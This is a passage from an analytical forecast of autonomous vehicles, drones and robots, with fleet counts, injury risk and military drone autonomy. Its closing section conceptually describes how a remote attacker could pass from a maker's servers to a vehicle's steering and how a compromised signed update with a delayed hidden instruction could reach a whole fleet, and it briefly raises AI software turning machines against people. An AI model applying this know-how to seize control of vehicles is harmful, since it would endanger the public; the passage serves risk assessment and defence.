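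If Waymo's results hold elsewhere, robotaxis will prevent injuries, but there may be too few of them by 2035 to change the world total much. If BCG's 1.32 million robotaxis each drove 55,000 miles a year, they would cover about 73 billion miles. Human drivers would cause around 900 deaths over that distance at the American death rate. Preventing all of them would get about 1% of the way to this report's threshold of 80,000, though the benefit would be larger in countries with more dangerous roads.

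Crash averages also give little information about faults shared by a whole fleet. Waymo's December 2025 recall covered 3,067 cars whose software could make them stop for a school bus, then drive on while its lights were still flashing. The company updated all the cars, but most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after that update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

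## Drones, civil and military

Companies run about 12,000 driverless vehicles on public roads, while owners in China alone had registered more than 4.78 million civil drones by mid-2026. Most of those drones are too light to injure anyone seriously unless they carry a payload. The main drones that can cause serious injury are crop sprayers and the weapons that Ukraine and Russia build by the million.

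### Civil drones by weight

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes estimates of how many civil drones are in use. It groups them by weight, with divisions at 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and 55 pounds (25 kg), where its rules change.

| American civil drones | 2025 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 250 g | 885,000 | About 600,000 |
| 250 g to 25 kg, recreational | 1.55 million | 1.62 million |
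| 250 g to 25 kg, commercial | 424,516 | 540,845 |
| Over 25 kg | 8,637 | 55,509 |

Drones in the last row are dangerous as built, and a few of the heaviest drones below 25 kg probably are too. Large drones make up about 0.3% of the American total today and would make up 2% in 2030.

The figure of 1.55 million recreational drones is uncertain. The FAA reports 323,079 registered hobbyists who operate an average of 3.0 drones each, or about 970,000 in total. The FAA's low and high estimates are 410,000 and 1.93 million. Using 970,000 would raise the dangerous share only to 0.4%.

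The forecast for large drones matters more, and it assumes growth of 46% a year. Owners registered 4,753 new large drones in 2025, 70% more than in 2024, even though registrations of new crop sprayers fell from 1,432 to 592. The FAA now relies partly on import data to predict this fleet, and those data look unreliable. More than half of the 3,787 "large" drones imported in 2025 came from Thailand and Croatia, at an average declared value of less than $65. A 25 kg drone costs more than that, so importers probably declared many small drones or parts under the wrong customs code.

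China's register has grown much faster. It held nearly 3.29 million drones at the end of 2025, 51% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's registered UAVs jump 51 pct in 2025* (2026). By the middle of 2026 it held 4.788 million, according to 每日经济新闻's *民航局：上半年，实名登记无人机总数突破478.8万架* (2026). The register grew by 46% in those six months, but flying hours were only 8% higher than in the same months a year before. Much of the increase probably came from owners registering drones they already had. New standards gave them one reason to register, because a drone must now be unable to take off if its identification system fails, according to Sixth Tone's *China mandates registration, real time tracking for civilian drones*.

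Official counts also depend on who keeps the register. China's industry ministry reported 5.29 million registered units of "low-altitude equipment" at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's low-altitude equipment sector grows fast during 2021-25* (2026). That is two million more than the aviation authority's figure for the same date. The European Union had over two million registered operators at the end of 2024, up about 20% in a year, according to DRONELIFE (2026). An operator can be a hobbyist or a whole company, as EASA's *Drone Operator Registration, Authorisations and Pilot Competency* explains, so the European figure can't be added to the others.

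Trade data allow a rough estimate of the number of drones worldwide. China exported 4.95 million drones in 2025, up from 3.27 million in 2022, as 최 reports in *민간 드론 세계 80%, 中 '저고도 경제' 10년내 시장 규모 70조원* (2026). The FAA's survey suggests that a drone lasts about three years on average. If drones last as long elsewhere, exports at the 2025 level would sustain about 15 million drones outside China. Adding the drones registered in China would bring the total to about 20 million.

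### Farm and delivery drones

Most heavy civil drones are on farms. A Chinese official, Zhu Weidong, said roughly 500,000 agricultural drones were in use worldwide, more than 300,000 of them in China, according to Yicai Global's *China’s First Big Policy Statement of 2026* (2026). The manufacturer DJI Agriculture (2026) claims that over 600,000 of its own drones are deployed, which is more than Zhu's total for all makers.

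DJI's figure is probably cumulative sales. AgFunderNews' *DJI report charts rapid rise in global adoption of ag spray drones* puts the company's total at about 400,000 at the end of 2024, and Shenzhen Government Online reports that DJI shipped more than 200,000 in 2025. Those add up to 600,000, with nothing subtracted for drones that crashed or wore out. Zhu's 500,000 is therefore the safer figure. It would be about 2.5% of the world's civil drones, though in China farm drones are nearly a tenth of registered drones.

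A crop sprayer usually flies up and down a field on a planned route while a pilot watches. American rules let one pilot control up to three at once, according to AgNavigator's *DJI drone report* (2025), so nobody steers each one continuously. Because the pilot has to be ready to step in, as in a level 3 car, sprayers count only towards the wide value of o. They count towards it because the pilot's commands pass through the drone's own electronics. Sprayers spend most of their time over fields with few people in them.

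Delivery drones need less attention, and Amazon's MK30 needs no operator. It carries up to 5 pounds, avoids aircraft and obstacles by itself, and checks that the drop area is clear before it releases a package, according to AVweb's *Amazon to Expand Drone Delivery to Nearly 500 U.S. Cities* (2026).

Companies seldom publish the size of these fleets, but delivery numbers allow a rough estimate. Amazon expects to make a million drone deliveries in 2026, or about 2,700 a day, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon really, really wants to make drone deliveries normal* (2026). If each drone makes 20 trips a day, Amazon needs about 140 drones on an average day. Uber and the drone company Zipline want to reach a million deliveries a day by the end of 2029, according to Exame's *Amazon, Walmart e Uber querem que seu próximo pacote chegue voando* (2026). At 20 trips each, that would take 50,000 drones.

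Such targets have a poor record. In 2013, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos said drone delivery was four or five years away. Drones now carry roughly one in 7,000 of the nearly 20 million parcels Amazon delivers each day in the United States. In Britain, where investigators are looking into a crash, regulators cap Amazon at 100 drone deliveries a day, as Popa reports in *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America* (2026).

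The heaviest civil drones are still in testing. ChinaTechNews' *Drone Surge Across China Expands From Heavy Cargo Aircraft to Mountain Power* (2026) describes cargo trials of the Changying-8, a 7-ton-class drone that can carry 3.5 tons for more than 3,000 km. A 7-ton aircraft flying at 180 km/h has about 50 times the kinetic energy of a car at 50 km/h.

Civil drones have done little physical harm so far. Amazon's drones hit a crane in Arizona and cut an internet cable in Texas in late 2025. In Europe, drones caused no deaths or serious injuries in 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA: No fatal accidents involving drones in 2024*. This record comes mostly from light drones flown by pilots, so it's weak evidence about heavy autonomous drones.

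If farmers keep buying about 200,000 sprayers a year and each lasts three to five years, the fleet will level off at 600,000 to 1 million. If sales double, the fleet will reach 1.2 to 2 million. A world total of 1 to 2 million heavy civil drones in 2036 seems reasonable, with sprayers still the large majority.

### What armies build

Production figures for military drones come mostly from the countries at war, which have reasons to exaggerate. In June 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine would make about 10 million drones by the end of the year (Костенко, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*, 2026). A month later he gave 10 million as the current yearly output and 20 million as the target (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions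 de drones* describes the 10 million as capacity, which may exceed actual output.

Another Ukrainian claim is harder to believe. According to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, said Ukraine plans to make 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026. Pilots steer these drones using the picture from an onboard camera. Ukraine makes even more bomber and interceptor drones, according to the same report, which would bring the total to over 16 million, far above the president's figure.

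Independent analysts estimate that Ukraine produced roughly 4 million drones in 2025 and expect it to produce 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'*. These are the best figures to use, though they are estimates and include naval drones. Ukraine uses its production claims to raise money. A deputy defence minister told NATO lawmakers that the country could build 20 million a year if its allies committed enough resources, and TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* reports that Kyiv wants $60 billion in military support and investment for 2026.

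The available estimate of Russian production, 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, comes from Ukrainian intelligence. TechRadar puts China's output at about 2 million, mostly cheap civilian models. That figure must be too low, since China exported more than twice as many in 2025, and it makes Ukraine's lead look larger than it is. It is unclear how many military drones China builds.

American production is no clearer. The Pentagon ordered another 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company in 2026. Ukraine builds that many in about two hours at the rate the analysts give, but a single order doesn't show how many drones the United States produces.

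| Country | Drones a year | Who gives the figure | How far it can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2025 | About 4 million | Independent analysts | Rough outside estimate |
| Ukraine, 2026 | 5 to 6 million | Independent analysts | Projection from 2025 |
| Ukraine, 2026 | 10 million | President Zelensky | Given as forecast, output and capacity |
| Russia | 1.2 to 1.8 million | Ukrainian intelligence | An enemy's estimate |
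| China | Military output unknown | – | Exports show only the civil scale |
| United States | Total unknown | – | One order of 1,320 is public |

### Weapons that are used once

For cars, the stock matters more than the flow, but most attack drones fly one mission and are destroyed. When production is steady, the stock is

stock = yearly production × average life in years

Assuming that a Ukrainian attack drone waits a month on average before use, production of 5.5 million a year gives a stock of about 460,000. Sales of 200,000 crop-spraying drones a year, each lasting three years, give a stock of 600,000. Sprayers would then outnumber Ukrainian attack drones at any one time, even though Ukraine builds about 27 attack drones for every sprayer sold.

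Each attack drone is used for one attempt to destroy something or kill someone, so the number built in a year is close to the number of attempts. While the fighting lasts, annual production is therefore a better measure than a count of existing drones, which would be misleading. Once the fighting stops, the number in stock becomes important. A country that kept building 5.5 million drones a year and stored them would have 11 million after two years, although batteries and electronics deteriorate in storage.

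### From steady flight to choosing a target

Almost every drone has **stabilised flight**, the simplest kind of autonomy. Sensors measure the drone's tilt, and software adjusts the motors many times a second to keep it level. The pilot still decides where it goes.

In **waypoint flight**, the drone follows a preset route, as crop sprayers do. A long-range attack drone can reach a fixed target, such as an oil terminal, the same way. Ukrainian drones have hit targets more than 2,000 km inside Russia. A drone that only follows waypoints can't detect a bus that has stopped beside the terminal.

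With **target holding**, a person selects a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight. Jamming the radio link at that point no longer protects the vehicle and may prevent the pilot from calling off the attack.

In **target selection**, the software searches an area and attacks whatever fits a description. People still choose the area and write the description, but nobody approves the individual target.

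A weapon that follows preset waypoints with no radio link already flies without an operator, and it needs no AI. The fear that an AI system might turn machines against people applies much more to software that selects targets, because a mistake or hostile change in that software determines who is hit.

There is no reliable public count of military drones at each stage. Most are probably still piloted, since FPV drones dominate Ukraine's plans and are designed around a pilot with a video link. Some FPV drones may be able to hold a target during the final approach. Radio jamming gives armies a reason to automate, but they can also keep the pilot in control by sending the signal through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, which radio jamming cannot block.

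Hit rates are just as uncertain, because armies and manufacturers supply them. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov claimed that drones had hit more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2026 and helped to kill or seriously wound about 167,000 soldiers. TechRadar warns that such figures are hard to verify. If Fedorov's figures cover roughly half a year, Ukraine built 2.75 to 5 million drones in that time, depending on whose production figure is right, which is three to six drones for each claimed hit.

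This ratio differs from a true hit rate because some drones only observe, some drop bombs and return, and several may hit the same truck. It also combines all the stages, so it can't show how much target holding helps.

Autonomy more clearly affects how many drones can attack together. A group with 1,000 FPV drones and 50 pilots can fly about 50 at a time. If the drones could find targets by themselves, the group could launch all 1,000 at once. Yearly casualties might not change much, but a single attack that kills a thousand people would become more likely.

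### Do military drones belong in the forecast?

The case for including military drones is that they are built to kill, and only a small share would have to operate without a pilot to outnumber the driverless vehicles on the roads. Of Ukraine's stock of 460,000 drones, 12,000 (2.6%) would have to be able to attack without a pilot. That is 0.2% of a year's production. No one can rule out that armies have already passed that point, especially if waypoint weapons count.

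But soldiers use these drones to harm people on purpose, unlike the machines in the rest of the forecast, and artillery would have killed some of the same people. If half of the 167,000 casualties that Fedorov claims were deaths, they alone would exceed the threshold of 80,000 deaths a year. The forecast would then have come true already, mostly because of piloted weapons, regardless of what happens with cars and robots. The baseline of 1.6 million deaths also excludes soldiers, so adding soldiers killed by drones would make the comparison inconsistent.

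Remote access is probably less common too. A cheap drone switched off in a crate can't receive a false update, though it may have left the factory with a fault or hidden instructions in software that thousands of other drones share.

The main forecast therefore excludes the intended use of military drones in war, which is better counted separately. It includes theft of these drones, common software faults and attacks that nobody ordered. Drones have already changed the physical threat to people near the front in Ukraine.

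### Criminals and armed groups

Police have reports of criminals using drones since about 2010, according to Europol findings in the Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech*. Gangs use them mainly to smuggle drugs and other contraband. Some pilots sell their services online, and organised criminals can now build advanced drones in small workshops.

Armed groups have also used drones to kill. In October 2016, a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while Venezuela's president was speaking, injuring seven soldiers. Both attacks needed explosives and people willing to use them, but no more autonomy than hobby drones already had.

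Reliable totals are hard to find. Euronews' fact-checkers found that drone-related disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025. That may overstate the rise in drone flights, since Europol warns that some reported drones turn out to be ordinary aircraft, according to Unmanned Airspace. Europol also recommends that European police set up a structured system for sharing information on criminal drone use, so the police probably don't have a good count either.

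Criminals could also get drones diverted from armies. If one in 10,000 of the 5.5 million drones Ukraine builds in a year went missing, criminals would get 550. They have little need for stolen airframes, because China exports nearly five million drones a year. A military drone is more valuable to them for its warhead, or for software that keeps tracking a target after jamming cuts the radio link. The risk of diversion therefore depends mostly on how well armies guard explosives and the more autonomous models, and it could rise when a war ends and large stocks remain.

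Police are less able than soldiers to stop such a drone. Jamming works against many commercial models, but it fails against those controlled through a fibre-optic cable and would also fail against one that no longer needs its pilot. An army can shoot the drone down over a battlefield, but in a city police have to avoid dropping it on people, and they want it intact to find out who sent it.

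## Robots in factories, warehouses, homes, farms and mines

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), the industry's association. Most are dangerous as built, and almost all run without anyone steering them. They outnumber the 12,000 or so driverless vehicles on public roads by about 400 to one. But they have hardly changed the risk to the public, because most are bolted to a factory floor.

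### Arms behind fences

The IFR uses the ISO definition of an industrial robot, which covers any reprogrammable arm that moves along at least three axes. The definition sets no minimum weight or force, so the 5 million robots the IFR counts include some small arms that couldn't crush anyone.

A typical robot arm repeats a fixed program. An engineer guides it through a job once, or draws the path on a computer, and the controller stores a list of positions, speeds and gripper commands. The arm then runs through the list thousands of times a day. Unless it has extra sensors, it can't distinguish a person in its path from a car door. Factories therefore put a fence around the arm, with a switch that stops the motors when anyone opens the gate.

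Such an arm meets most of the conditions in the forecast, but the four shares don't measure how many people a machine can reach. A total that mixed fenced arms with robotaxis would be almost all arms, so the two need separate counts.

Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. The number in use grew by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 robots must have left service. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that the IFR had expected 575,000 installations in 2025 and more than 700,000 a year by 2028, so its forecast for 2025 was slightly low. The number in use will reach about 9.5 million at the end of 2036 if it keeps growing by 410,000 a year, or 13 million if it grows by 9% a year.

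There is room for that much growth. Manufacturers worldwide have an average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, while those in South Korea have 1,066. If every country reached South Korea's ratio with the manufacturing workforce it has now, the world would have about 35 million industrial robots.

Large corporate plans mostly involve conventional industrial robots. Toyota says it may need around 400,000 robots from 2028. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) explains that most would be conventional industrial equipment, some of it replacing older machines, and not humanoids as some readers assumed. Toyota puts the cost at close to 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) a year but hasn't approved a budget.

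### Robots that share the floor with people

Collaborative arms, which work without a fence, make up roughly a tenth of new industrial robots. Most still stand on a bench or a fixed base, so they can reach only people working next to them.

Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024. These robots work outside manufacturing, doing jobs such as cleaning floors or carrying goods. About 117,000 of those sold in 2025 were for transport and logistics, up 14% from 102,900 in 2024. Sales of all the other kinds together grew by about a third.

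Transport robots vary enormously in weight. Some carry a tray of parts, while one described in the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) moves 20 tons at a time. Most work indoors, away from public traffic, and many large warehouses keep people out of the area where the robots drive.

Amazon, which builds its own warehouse robots, said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth. Including the robots that other companies have bought in recent years, there are probably between 1 and 2 million mobile robots in warehouses and factories. If sales of transport robots keep growing by 14% a year and each robot lasts eight years, about 2.6 million will be in use at the end of 2036, not counting those Amazon builds.

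Homes have far more robots than warehouses, but nearly all are vacuum cleaners, which can't seriously injure anyone, or lawnmowers, which are barely capable of it. A household robot would need arms and some weight to cause worse injuries, so humanoids matter to the forecast despite their small number.

### How many humanoids there are

Sources disagree on how many humanoid robots companies sold in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted about 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, while *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) gives an estimate of over 20,000 from the research firm Interact Analysis.

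The IFR's figure is low partly because it excludes consumer and military robots and requires a humanoid to operate autonomously in a place designed for people. It doesn't require legs. According to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), the Chinese maker Unitree argues that a human-looking torso on wheels isn't a humanoid, and that its rival AgiBot leads the market only by counting such machines.

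The other figures come from People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026), IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), CNMRA, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

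| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | About 7,000 | – | Sales for industrial and professional use |
| Omdia | About 13,000 | – | Shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 | Installations, then shipments |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 | Shipments |
| Interact Analysis | Over 20,000 | – | Production |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 | Shipments |
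| Chinese robot-application alliance | About 20,000 | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
| Chinese humanoid industry group | – | Over 40,000 | Shipments from China; method undisclosed |

Unitree reported in its listing prospectus that it shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025, about 1,300 more than Omdia estimated, so the lower counts probably miss some robots. The higher counts may also be unreliable. The alliance reports that Leju, another Chinese maker, shipped more than 2,000 in 2025, while Omdia estimates between 150 and 500.

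| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | About 5,100 | 9,700 | About 4,600 |
| Unitree | 5,511 | Over 7,000 | About 4,200 |
| UBTECH | 1,079 | About 1,000 | About 3,200 |
| Galbot | Over 1,000 | Over 1,100 | About 800 |
| Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics | 150 to 500 each | – | – |

The 2026 figures are Counterpoint's or are calculated from its market shares. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. The three columns for AgiBot add up to about 19,400. This is consistent with the company's statement that it had built 20,000 by September, reported in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

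There are probably 50,000 to 70,000 humanoid robots in the world, and many are small. Unitree's best-selling model, the G1, is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg. If its centre of mass drops half a metre in a fall, gravity adds about 170 joules of energy, roughly a third of the energy of a falling full-size humanoid. Small humanoids like the G1 need a tool or payload to be dangerous.

### Who buys them, and who steers them

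Entertainment and research still account for most of the demand for humanoid robots. According to Counterpoint, 33.6% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, 27% to research or producing training data, 19% to guiding or serving visitors, 12.8% to factories and 4.9% to warehouses.

Smart Analytics Global says instead that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments. Both claims can be right if "commercial" includes robots that greet shoppers or dance at events.

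Even the humanoid robots in factories are mostly still being tested. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoids in single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers per plant. Wang reports that only about 10% of those made in 2025 went into real-world use, and Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) adds that most of these were in small trials, with hardly any large, long-term installations that clearly paid for themselves. In December 2026, Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse work as proof of concept. The recent growth came from places such as the Chimelong theme parks, where AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots by the end of the year.

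Shipment counts don't show whether a person is steering. Human operators often use a headset or hand controllers to move robots and record their motion as training data. Home robots may also need an operator. When the company 1X opened orders for its $20,000 humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said its staff could remotely guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. At the 2026 Beijing half marathon for humanoids, 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation, according to IDC.

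Even if every humanoid in a factory or warehouse is autonomous, at most about 9,000 are doing useful work on their own. Applying Counterpoint's shares to nine months of shipments gives about 6,700, and the 10% in real-world use from 2025 adds 2,000. The true number is probably well below 9,000, since many of these robots are in trials with staff close by. Guides and dancing robots may also run without anyone steering them, but a dancing robot that plays back a stored routine isn't making decisions.

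### From camera image to movement

Robot makers hope to replace stored routines with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movement. It usually starts as a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, so it can already recognize a mug. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work. For each moment, a recording contains the camera images, the instruction, the joint positions and the movement that came next.

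In its simplest form, the training makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

(a − f(images, instruction, joint positions))²

where a is the movement in the recording and f is the network's prediction. Many newer models instead start from random movements and refine them in several steps. This helps when there are two good ways to do a job, such as reaching around a bottle from the left or the right, since the average of the two would knock the bottle over.

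Suppose someone tells the robot to put a mug in the sink. The model uses the latest images to predict a short series of movements, perhaps enough for one second. The motors carry out some of them, the cameras take new pictures, and the model predicts again. If someone slides the mug across the table, the robot can adjust at the next prediction, whereas a fixed program would close the gripper where the mug used to be.

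Some companies now add a world model, which predicts what will happen after a movement. Counterpoint says this makes up for the VLA's limited ability to model physical rules and helps with long tasks, but gives no test results.

An engineer can read a fixed program line by line and fence off the space the robot uses, but can't list every movement a vision-language-action model (VLA) might produce. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) says AI-driven autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight much more complex, according to The Robot Report. A robot that accepts plain-language instructions can also switch to a new task without reprogramming, including a harmful one if nothing blocks it.

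### Tests in unfamiliar places

The most relevant test for homes is in a 2025 paper by the American company Physical Intelligence. Robots running its model π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data. Performance improved as the company trained on more homes, and with about 100 of them the model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes. This is good evidence that varied training data helps robots cope with new rooms. But the company ran the tests itself and gave credit for partial progress, and the robots still made mistakes.

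Outside researchers got weaker results from an earlier model, Physical Intelligence's π0. In *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025), a University of Pennsylvania team tested it on tasks and objects of their own choosing, without training it further. Over more than 300 trials, the robot got about 42% of the way through a task on average. No factory would accept that performance, but it is real progress, because a few years earlier most models would have failed completely in an unfamiliar laboratory.

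*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* (2025), a Toyota Research Institute study of how quickly a general model can learn a new job, reports about 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each model and task. Models first trained on many tasks needed three to five times less data to learn a new one than models trained from scratch. For now, the practical way to bring general models into factories is probably to show them each new job.

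All three tests used models from 2025, and newer ones are likely to be better. But robots are still far from dependable, because the chance of failure grows with each step in a job. If a job has ten steps and the robot completes each one 95% of the time, it finishes the job 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 90% of the time.

Small tests also can't prove high reliability. If a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 trials, its true success rate is plausibly between 67% and 89%. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

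### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

Forecasters have been too cautious about humanoid sales so far. In July 2024, Omdia (2024) predicted shipments of 38,000 in 2030, but by Counterpoint's count, makers passed that number in the first nine months of 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Omdia now thinks annual shipments could exceed a million by the early 2030s.

| Forecaster | Humanoids shipped in 2030 |
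|---|---|
| Omdia, in 2024 | 38,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | 446,000 (China only) |
| Smart Analytics Global | 500,000 |
| IDC | Over 510,000 |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million |

Morgan Stanley's forecast, which Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports, excludes prototypes and robots that makers build for their own use. Bank of America's forecast starts from 90,000 shipments in 2026. That looks too high given Counterpoint's figures, because makers would have to ship 52,000 robots in the fourth quarter to reach it.

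Robots are selling well, but so far mostly not to the industries that forecasters expected to buy them. Counterpoint expected total installations to pass 100,000 by 2027, which looks likely. It also expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of that year's robots, but factories and warehouses took less than 18% in the first half of 2026. Theme parks and laboratories can support sales of tens of thousands a year, but sales of a million would need buyers who want the robots for their labour.

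Price is the easiest obstacle to measure. UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, or roughly $109,000 each. According to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, Smart Analytics Global expects revenue of about $1.6 billion from 60,000 robots in 2026. That average is lower, at about $27,000 each, because so many of the robots are small. Based on Morgan Stanley's figures, the average price in China would fall from about $71,000 in 2026 to $34,000 in 2030.

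IDC says that over 80% of users plan to use robots for palletizing, handling, picking or machine tending within three years. A simple gripper can do much of this early work, but cooking, nursing and repair would need much better hands. IDC also expects humanoids on wheels to grow fastest, at about 120% a year, because they are stable and suit indoor floors.

Few forecasts reach 2035. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2024 that manufacturers would ship 1.4 million humanoid robots in 2035. The scenarios below extend the forecasts for 2030 and assume that a robot lasts five years.

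| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2030 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1.2 million |
| Growth per year after 2030 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Sales in 2035 | 200,000 | 1.5 million | 9 million |
| In use at the end of 2035 | 0.8 million | 5 million | 24 million |
| Price of a full-size robot | Stays near $100,000 | Falls to about $30,000 | Falls below $15,000 |
| Reliability | Staff must stay close by | Works a full shift at familiar tasks | Works for days in unfamiliar places |
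| Hands | Simple grippers | Grippers and basic fingers | Close to human hands |

The low scenario requires little more than continued growth in the novelty market. The middle scenario seems the most likely, and is possible with today's methods if reliability improves steadily. The high scenario needs several advances at once, although AI could speed up research and manufacturing. Even 24 million humanoids would equal only about 1.5% of the number of road vehicles, but many would be in homes, close to children and old people.

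### Mines, farms and building sites

Mine trucks are the heaviest land machines that run without an operator. A large one can weigh 500 tonnes when loaded, and at 40 km/h it has about 180 times the kinetic energy of a car at 50 km/h. Driverless trucks have worked in Australian mines since 2008. By the end of 2024, Caterpillar and Komatsu had each put roughly 700 into service, and Chinese mines probably had more than 2,000. China has added many since, including 100 electric trucks that started work together at the Yimin coal mine in May 2025. A reasonable estimate of the world total today is 5,000 to 10,000.

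Mines suit automation because the same trucks drive the same roads all day and the owner decides who may enter. A central computer assigns each truck a route, which the truck follows using satellite positioning. Radar and laser sensors detect obstacles. Other vehicles on the site transmit their positions, and workers on foot may carry a button that stops the trucks by radio. These precautions protect a few hundred trained people, and a hijacked truck would have to leave the mine to threaten anyone else.

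Many tractors already steer themselves along a satellite-guided line, but a farmer normally sits in the cab, much like the driver of a level 2 car. In 2022, John Deere presented a tractor that ploughs with nobody on board. Ground-based farm machines that work without an operator, including small weeding robots, probably number in the low thousands. That number could rise quickly if makers sell kits or updates that let self-steering tractors work without a driver. Walkers and children can enter a field more easily than a mine, though few people do.

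Building sites are harder to automate because the ground changes every day and many trades share the space. Some rollers, bulldozers and excavators can now work without an operator, mostly in trials or on large, open sites. There are probably no more than several hundred of these machines.

There are about as many of these off-road machines in total as there are robotaxis in the world. If there are 10,000 now and the number grows by 25% a year, there will be about 93,000 in ten years, less than 1% of the number of industrial robots that factories are likely to have by then.

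## How one command can reach many machines, and what blocks it

Robotaxis, recent private cars and warehouse robots usually have a data link to another computer. Whether a stranger could use that link to move one of these machines depends on what lies between the link and the motors. In most of the car hacks that researchers have published since 2024, they could unlock or start many cars but couldn't drive any.

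### From a distant computer to the wheels

A remote attacker has to get through four stages. First, they need a connection to the machine, usually over a mobile network. Second, they have to break into the maker's servers or a computer on board. Third, they have to reach the safety-critical network, which carries commands to the steering, brakes and motors, and which careful designers keep separate from the radio and maps. Finally, the controllers on that network have to accept the command and carry it out.

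An owner's phone app legitimately uses part of the same route. When the owner taps a button to unlock the car, the phone sends a request to the maker's server. The server checks the account and forwards the command to the car's modem, and a computer in the car opens the locks. An intruder who takes over the account can also unlock the car. But the app can't steer the car, so to do that the intruder would have to run their own program inside the car and get it past whatever separates the modem from the steering.

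Some manufacturers give their servers limited control over a vehicle's motion. General Motors says its OnStar service can slow a stolen car to idle speed while leaving the brakes and steering working, according to OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*. Someone who misused that command could slow cars but couldn't make them swerve.

The share of connected machines is therefore only an upper limit on the share that a stranger could drive. The connected share is itself uncertain. In 2019, SecurityWeek's *Connected Cars Could be a Threat to National Security, Group Claims* put it at about 20% of American cars and forecast that it would pass 60% by 2022. That forecast can't be right for the whole fleet, because new cars replace only about 6% of the fleet a year and would have added roughly 20 percentage points by then, but it may describe new cars. Nearly every robotaxi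 is connected, because its operator has to send it passengers.

### Why one success can cover a fleet

Once an attacker has a working method, the total work of using it on n machines is roughly

F + m × n

where F is the work of finding the method and m is the extra work for each machine. Suppose F is 1,000 hours. If the attacker has to get within Bluetooth range of each car, m might be one hour, and reaching 1,000 cars takes 2,000 hours. If the method works through the maker's server, m is close to zero. Reaching 1,000 cars then takes about 1,000 hours, and so does reaching a million.

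Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) describes a Swedish study, led by Srijita Basu, of 413 car software flaws reported between 2022 and 2024. The share found in phone apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in a decade. Ten years earlier, most flaws were in the vehicle's own controls. Some of the change may reflect where researchers look, since a web service is easier to study than a locked controller. A flaw can also affect several brands at once, because competing carmakers buy the same chips.

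Software updates give an intruder the most power, because an update can replace the program that controls the machine. Makers protect updates with digital signatures. The maker uses a secret key to compute a code from the update file, and the machine checks that code with a matching public key before installing the update. If someone changes even one character of the file, the check fails.

A signature identifies who approved an update file, so it offers no protection if an intruder reaches the maker's signing system or the maker approves a bad update by mistake. A maker can limit the damage by sending each update to a few machines first. If the first batch is 1% of a fleet of a million cars, a fault that appears within a day would affect 10,000 of them. A hidden instruction set to run a month later would still get through, because the first 10,000 cars would behave normally until then.

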